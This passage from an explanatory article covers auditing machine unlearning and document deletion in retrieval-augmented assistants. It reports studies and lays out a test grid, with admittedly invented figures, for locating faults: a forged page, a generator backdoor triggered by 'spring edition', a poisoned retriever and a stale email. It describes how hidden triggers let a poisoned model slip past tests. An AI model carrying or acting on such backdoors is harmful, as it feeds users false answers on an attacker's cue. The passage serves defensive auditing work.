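Word overlap is also a poor measure for false facts. "The lesion is benign" and "the lesion is malignant" share most of their words, so a model that had corrected its diagnosis would still get a high forget score. Nor would a low score show that the model now gives the right diagnosis. The task was easier than a real case of poisoning because every method received the complete list of false examples.

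Xu and colleagues got more encouraging results than ICU-Bench in a smaller test with private data. They split the forget set into three parts and removed them one after another. With "I don't know" tuning, overlap with the private answers was 67.6 per cent after the first round, 10.2 after the second and 1.4 after the third. But they ran only three rounds and tested each part only in the round that removed it, so earlier parts could have come back unnoticed.

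### Comparison with a retrained model and tests with altered inputs

Sarwar and colleagues list evaluation and resistance to attacks among the open problems of multimodal unlearning. One gap in evaluation is the lack of comparison with a retrained model. This comparison is feasible for invented people, because researchers can fine-tune a second copy of the model without data about them. Yet in most of the results above, lower accuracy on the forget set always counts as better, and only CLEAR's main results include a score for the distance from a retrained model.

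Sarwar and colleagues also distinguish forgetting single examples from forgetting whole concepts. For the departing employee, removing one portrait is not enough if the model still recognises her in another. MLLMU-Bench gives some idea of the difference through an altered test set with new poses and reworded questions. When the task was to forget 5 per cent of the people, MANU lowered LLaVA's multiple-choice accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on the original pictures and questions, but by only 6.2 points on the altered set.

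Those changes were not meant to defeat the unlearning, but researchers who deliberately alter inputs have recovered answers that unlearned models had suppressed. A retrieval system could also restore the recognition that Huo and colleagues' method removes if it retrieves a stored copy of the employee's portrait with her name in the caption.

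## Testing whether the removal worked

After changing the store or the weights, the company needs to check whether the assistant still gives the wrong answer. Asking once about the travel limit isn't enough, because another wording might retrieve a second copy of the false claim, or the question might lack the trigger. A refusal would also look like success, even if the assistant now refused every question.

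### Deleting a record and forbidding a fact

People usually ask for a fact to be removed, such as an employee's illness, but a store holds records, such as documents and web pages. Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026), in *Deletion Isn’t Enough*, call this the record–fact mismatch. In their example, one record covers Alice's job at Acme, her colleague Bob and her medical condition. Only the condition is confidential. If the operator deletes the whole record, the assistant may no longer be able to say who Bob is. The assistant may still reveal the condition, because another record or the generator's weights may contain it.

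Keeping the record carries a different risk. If a user asks who Bob is, the assistant may answer correctly but add that Alice has the condition. Checking the retrieval log would not reveal this disclosure, because the log lists only a record the assistant was allowed to use.

An audit has to check separately which records the system retrieves or cites and which facts appear in its answers. To check the records, the auditor needs a list of every copy, including duplicates, redirects and alternative titles. Tran and colleagues cite a case in which Microsoft's Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

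### The same questions before and after deletion

Tavakoli and Sanderson tested their audit on claims from FEVER, a set of factual statements linked to Wikipedia pages. They revoked some of those pages and asked the same questions in three states of the system: before deletion, after deleting the pages and rebuilding the index, and with the original index plus a filter that removes revoked pages from the search results. They kept the prompts and all other settings the same.

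The retriever was BM25, which scores a page by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. It returned ten pages, and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answer or declined for lack of evidence. The test used 1,000 questions about revoked facts and 8,268 lawful control questions that did not depend on any revoked page.

The measure of retrieval quality is mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10). A question scores 1 if the right page ranks first, 1/2 if second, and so on, or 0 if it isn't in the top ten. The table gives the average as a percentage. The second row is a new calculation from the published figures.

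| | Before deletion | After deletion and re-indexing | With filtering at retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that disclose the revoked fact | 17.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| The same, as a share of answered questions | 19.3% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Refusals | 12.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Retrieval quality on lawful questions (MRR@10) | 52.3 | 52.7 | 40.4 |
| Answers with at least one citation | 64.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |

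Deletion and filtering both stopped most disclosures. The difference between 0.5 and 1.0 per cent is too small to favour either, since the published 95 per cent confidence intervals (0.2 to 1.4 and 0.5 to 2.0) overlap.

Filtering appears to have lowered retrieval quality by almost a quarter. Tavakoli and Sanderson attribute this to weaker pages moving up to fill the gaps left by the filter. But removing revoked pages from a ranking can only leave a permitted page where it was or move it up, so this shouldn't lower the score on lawful questions. Deletion removed the same pages without any loss of quality. One possible cause of the drop is that the filter also blocked some permitted pages. A company should measure the effect of its own filter and not assume that filtering always causes such a drop.

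Tavakoli and Sanderson call their figures illustrative and don't expect them to carry over unchanged to other systems. They tested one retriever and one generator, and the retriever used no embeddings.

### What refusals hide

To see how much refusals contribute to a low disclosure rate, one can divide by the share of questions that the system answered:

disclosure among answered questions = disclosure among all questions / (1 − refusal rate)

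The correction is small here. After deletion, it raises the disclosure rate from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent (0.5 / 0.735). It would matter much more for a system that refused 95 per cent of questions and disclosed the fact in response to 0.5 per cent, because one in ten of its answers would disclose it.

It is not entirely clear whether the published disclosure rates are shares of all questions or only of those answered. Tavakoli and Sanderson say they used all 1,000 questions and counted refusals as non-disclosures, but the printed confidence intervals fit samples of about 880, 735 and 730, the numbers of questions answered. If the published rates leave out refusals, the rates for all questions are about 15.0, 0.4 and 0.7 per cent. Either way, disclosure falls by more than 90 per cent.

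By the stated definition, the system disclosed the fact for 5 of the 1,000 questions after deletion, refused 265 and gave some other answer to 730. An invented birthplace would count among the 730, because it doesn't disclose the real one. About 92 per cent of the answers after deletion had no citation, so a reader would have had no source to check. An audit should therefore count false answers as well as disclosures and refusals.

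The reported results for the control questions have a similar gap. They cover only retrieval quality, which shows that the right page still reached the generator about as often after deletion. They don't show whether the generator still answered those questions correctly or how often it refused to answer.

### Where the remaining disclosures come from

After someone's birthplace is deleted, the system might still name it, either because the generator learned it in training or because another page implies it. Tavakoli and Sanderson observe the system only from outside, so they can't tell these two causes apart.

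Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, turn retrieval off to test whether a model that still answers correctly after a deletion is relying on its weights or on the remaining database. They tested a small model (382 million parameters) trained to look facts up in a database instead of storing them in its weights. They asked each question with the full database, then with the fact and its aliases deleted, and finally with the fact deleted and retrieval off. An answer that is still correct with retrieval off must come from the weights, while one that is correct after the deletion only when retrieval is on must depend on what is left in the database.

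In 12,228 such tests, the model gave the deleted answer without retrieval only about 13 times (0.11 per cent). With retrieval on, it gave the answer in 0.7 per cent of tests using the database released with the model. On databases that the researchers had filled with several entries leading to the same answer, it did so in 13.6 per cent of tests, compared with about 33 per cent before any deletion. In one case, the researchers had deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the model found the city in an entry on the seat of government.

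That deletion succeeded in removing the record, since the second entry states a different fact, but it failed to remove the fact itself. Such failures were more likely because the system returned the closest remaining entry even when the match was poor. The special databases held only 100 to 240 facts each, so the 13.6 per cent figure does not predict the result for a large store.

The low rate without retrieval may understate what the model's weights contain, because the lookup returned "unknown" and the model may have just repeated that word. The result is even weaker evidence about ordinary generators, which learn facts from their training text. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) reports incomplete removal in an image classifier with an editable memory. After the researchers deleted memory entries without changing the weights, tests could still detect that the deleted images had been in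 the training data.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the company asks its repaired assistant n questions and never gets the wrong answer. If the true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the highest p for which this chance is still at least 5 per cent:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of n questions produces no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 300 questions, the rate is probably below 1 per cent, and lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 questions. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, a test of 100 questions has a 61 per cent chance of showing no failures, but an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a day would give about 500 wrong answers daily.

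The bound holds only if the questions are independent. Six rewordings of each of 50 questions are not 300 independent tests, because rewordings of the same question will mostly retrieve the same documents and succeed or fail together. The bound also requires that the auditor notice every disclosure. If an automatic checker catches a share s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(n·s). With 300 questions and a checker that catches four in five disclosures, it is 1.25 per cent.

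Passing a test doesn't rule out a trigger that the test questions never contain. In case (c) of the travel example, the assistant would pass three million questions without the words "quick check". If the company drew its test questions from real logs instead, perhaps one in 10,000 would contain the phrase. The overall failure rate would then be 0.01 per cent, far below the bound of 1 per cent. The bound would be correct for the average user, but an attacker who knows the phrase could get the wrong answer every time.

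If the trigger is in a document, as in case (b), asking more questions helps only if those questions retrieve additional documents. A thousand questions about the travel limit may all retrieve the same five pages and never the newsletter with the words "spring edition".

### A test grid for the four cases

To find the faulty part, a company can change one thing at a time. It can switch the store on or off, use the original weights or the repaired or replacement weights, and leave out a suspected trigger or place it in the question, a retrieved text or a retrieved image. A trigger can't be in a retrieved item when the store is off, so there are six combinations for each set of weights, or twelve in all.

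The results in the next table are invented. Each column represents a separate company with a single fault, and nobody has edited its store. Each cell shows how many of 50 questions got the answer 900, first with the original weights and then with the repaired ones. Case (b) has two columns because its trigger can be a phrase or a visual pattern.

| Store | Place of trigger | (a) Forged page | (b) Generator, phrase | (b) Generator, visual pattern | (c) Retriever | (d) Old email |
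|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 45 → 1 |
| Off | Question | 0 → 0 | 9 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 44 → 1 |
| On | None | 48 → 48 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 47 → 46 |
| On | Question | 48 → 47 | 8 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 47 → 0 | 47 → 46 |
| On | Retrieved text | 47 → 48 | 46 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 46 → 47 |
| On | Retrieved image | 48 → 48 | 0 → 0 | 44 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 47 → 46 |

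In case (a), the wrong answer appears whenever the store is on, with or without a trigger, and new weights make no difference, so the fault must be in the store. Case (d) looks the same once the company has repaired the weights. The two differ only in the tests with the original weights and the store off, where the generator in case (d) still gave the figure of 900. Unlearning removed that figure from the weights, but the old email brought it back into the answers. A company that has not kept its original weights can't tell the two cases apart, but it has to check the store in both.

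In case (b), the generator reacts strongly to the trigger phrase "spring edition" in a retrieved text but only weakly to the same phrase in a question. Someone who tested the phrase only in questions would see 8 or 9 wrong answers out of 50 and mistake the backdoor for a minor fault.

The failure in case (c) occurs only when the question contains the phrase and the store is on, which suggests that the generator is sound and the retriever is choosing the wrong document. To confirm this, the company can skip the retriever and give the generator the same question with a saved set of correct passages. If the generator then answers 400, the fault is in the retriever. With images, a tester can likewise put a picture with the suspected pattern straight into the context. Otherwise, a low count might only mean that the retriever never found the picture.

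Real systems can have two faults at once. If cases (a) and (b) occur together, the forged page produces the answer 900 in nearly every test with the store on, and the backdoor stays hidden until somebody deletes the page. The company should therefore rerun the whole grid after each repair.

Fifty questions are enough to find a strong fault but not to show that a cell is clean, because even with no failures in 50, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent in all twelve cells takes 3,600 answers for each suspected trigger.

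Counting only the 900s would also miss a trigger that now produces a different wrong answer. It is better to record each answer as the attacker's, correct, wrong in some other way, or a refusal. With the store off, the generator has no source for the current limit, so it should say it doesn't know. Lower accuracy on true facts that a model should forget isn't always better either. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that the models with the lowest accuracy on the forget set agreed least with a retrained model on new questions.

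Averaging over the grid would hide a serious fault. If one cell fails in 46 of 50 tests and the other eleven never fail, the average failure rate is under 8 per cent. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, define success by the worst route instead:

recoverability = highest average score over all conditions and all permitted strategies

The score measures how much of the forgotten fact an answer reveals. A system passes only if its score stays below a fixed threshold in every condition tested.

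### Evaluations that fill more than one cell

Lin and colleagues tested how an assistant with unlearned weights answers alone, with a memory, with a search tool and with both. The facts come from TOFU, the set of invented authors. According to a note on the set-up, the memory and the search pages never contained the facts to be forgotten. If so, neither could bring those facts back, and this is not the direct test of case (d) that it appears to be. The researchers also tested the original models only without memory and search, so there is no baseline for the unlearned models that used them.

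*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) comes closer by comparing removal from the weights alone, from the memory alone and from both, for an assistant that answers medical questions. With removal from the weights alone, it was easier to tell which data the model had learned from. With removal from the memory alone, the accuracy results were worse than with both. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that after the joint removal in this study, searches of the memory returned none of the deleted entries, but the assistant still answered 73 per cent of the questions in the forget set correctly. This may reflect leftover knowledge or general medical competence, since a model that had never seen those questions could also answer many of them. Comparison with a retrained model would help to decide between the two.

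Liang and colleagues asked six generators the same questions with and without a genuine image. Average accuracy was 84 per cent with the image and 49 per cent without it. Deleting a poisoned image may therefore leave accuracy near the lower figure unless a genuine image replaces it, and a test that only checks for the attacker's answer wouldn't reveal this.

| Evaluation | Store | Weights | Backdoor trigger |
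|---|---|---|---|
| Tavakoli and Sanderson | Full, deleted, filtered | One version | None |
| Raeesi and Roed | Full, deleted, off | One version | None |
| *Agentic Unlearning* | Memory before and after deletion | Before and after unlearning | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Off or on, apparently without the forgotten facts | Before and after unlearning | None |
| Liang and colleagues | No image, genuine image, edited image | Six models, none repaired | None |

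All five leave out backdoor triggers. The studies of backdoor removal and the multimodal benchmarks with invented people belong in the rows with the store off. So for repaired weights, the rows with a trigger in a retrieved text or image appear to be empty, though unpublished company tests may fill them.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* proposes a way to report such gaps. The auditor marks every cell as passed, failed or untested and gives two figures:

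tested share = tested cells / all cells

passed share = passed cells / all cells

The survey also lets auditors give more weight to more dangerous routes. Without weights, a company that has tested four of the twelve cells and passed three would report 33 per cent tested and 25 per cent passed. Both figures depend on how the auditor divides the grid, so companies can compare them only if they use the same cells. Each result holds only for the time of the test, so the survey recommends testing again after events such as further training, an index rebuild or the reconnection of an old copy of the store. Auditors need to inspect the files separately to find deleted vectors and backups that never appear in an answer.
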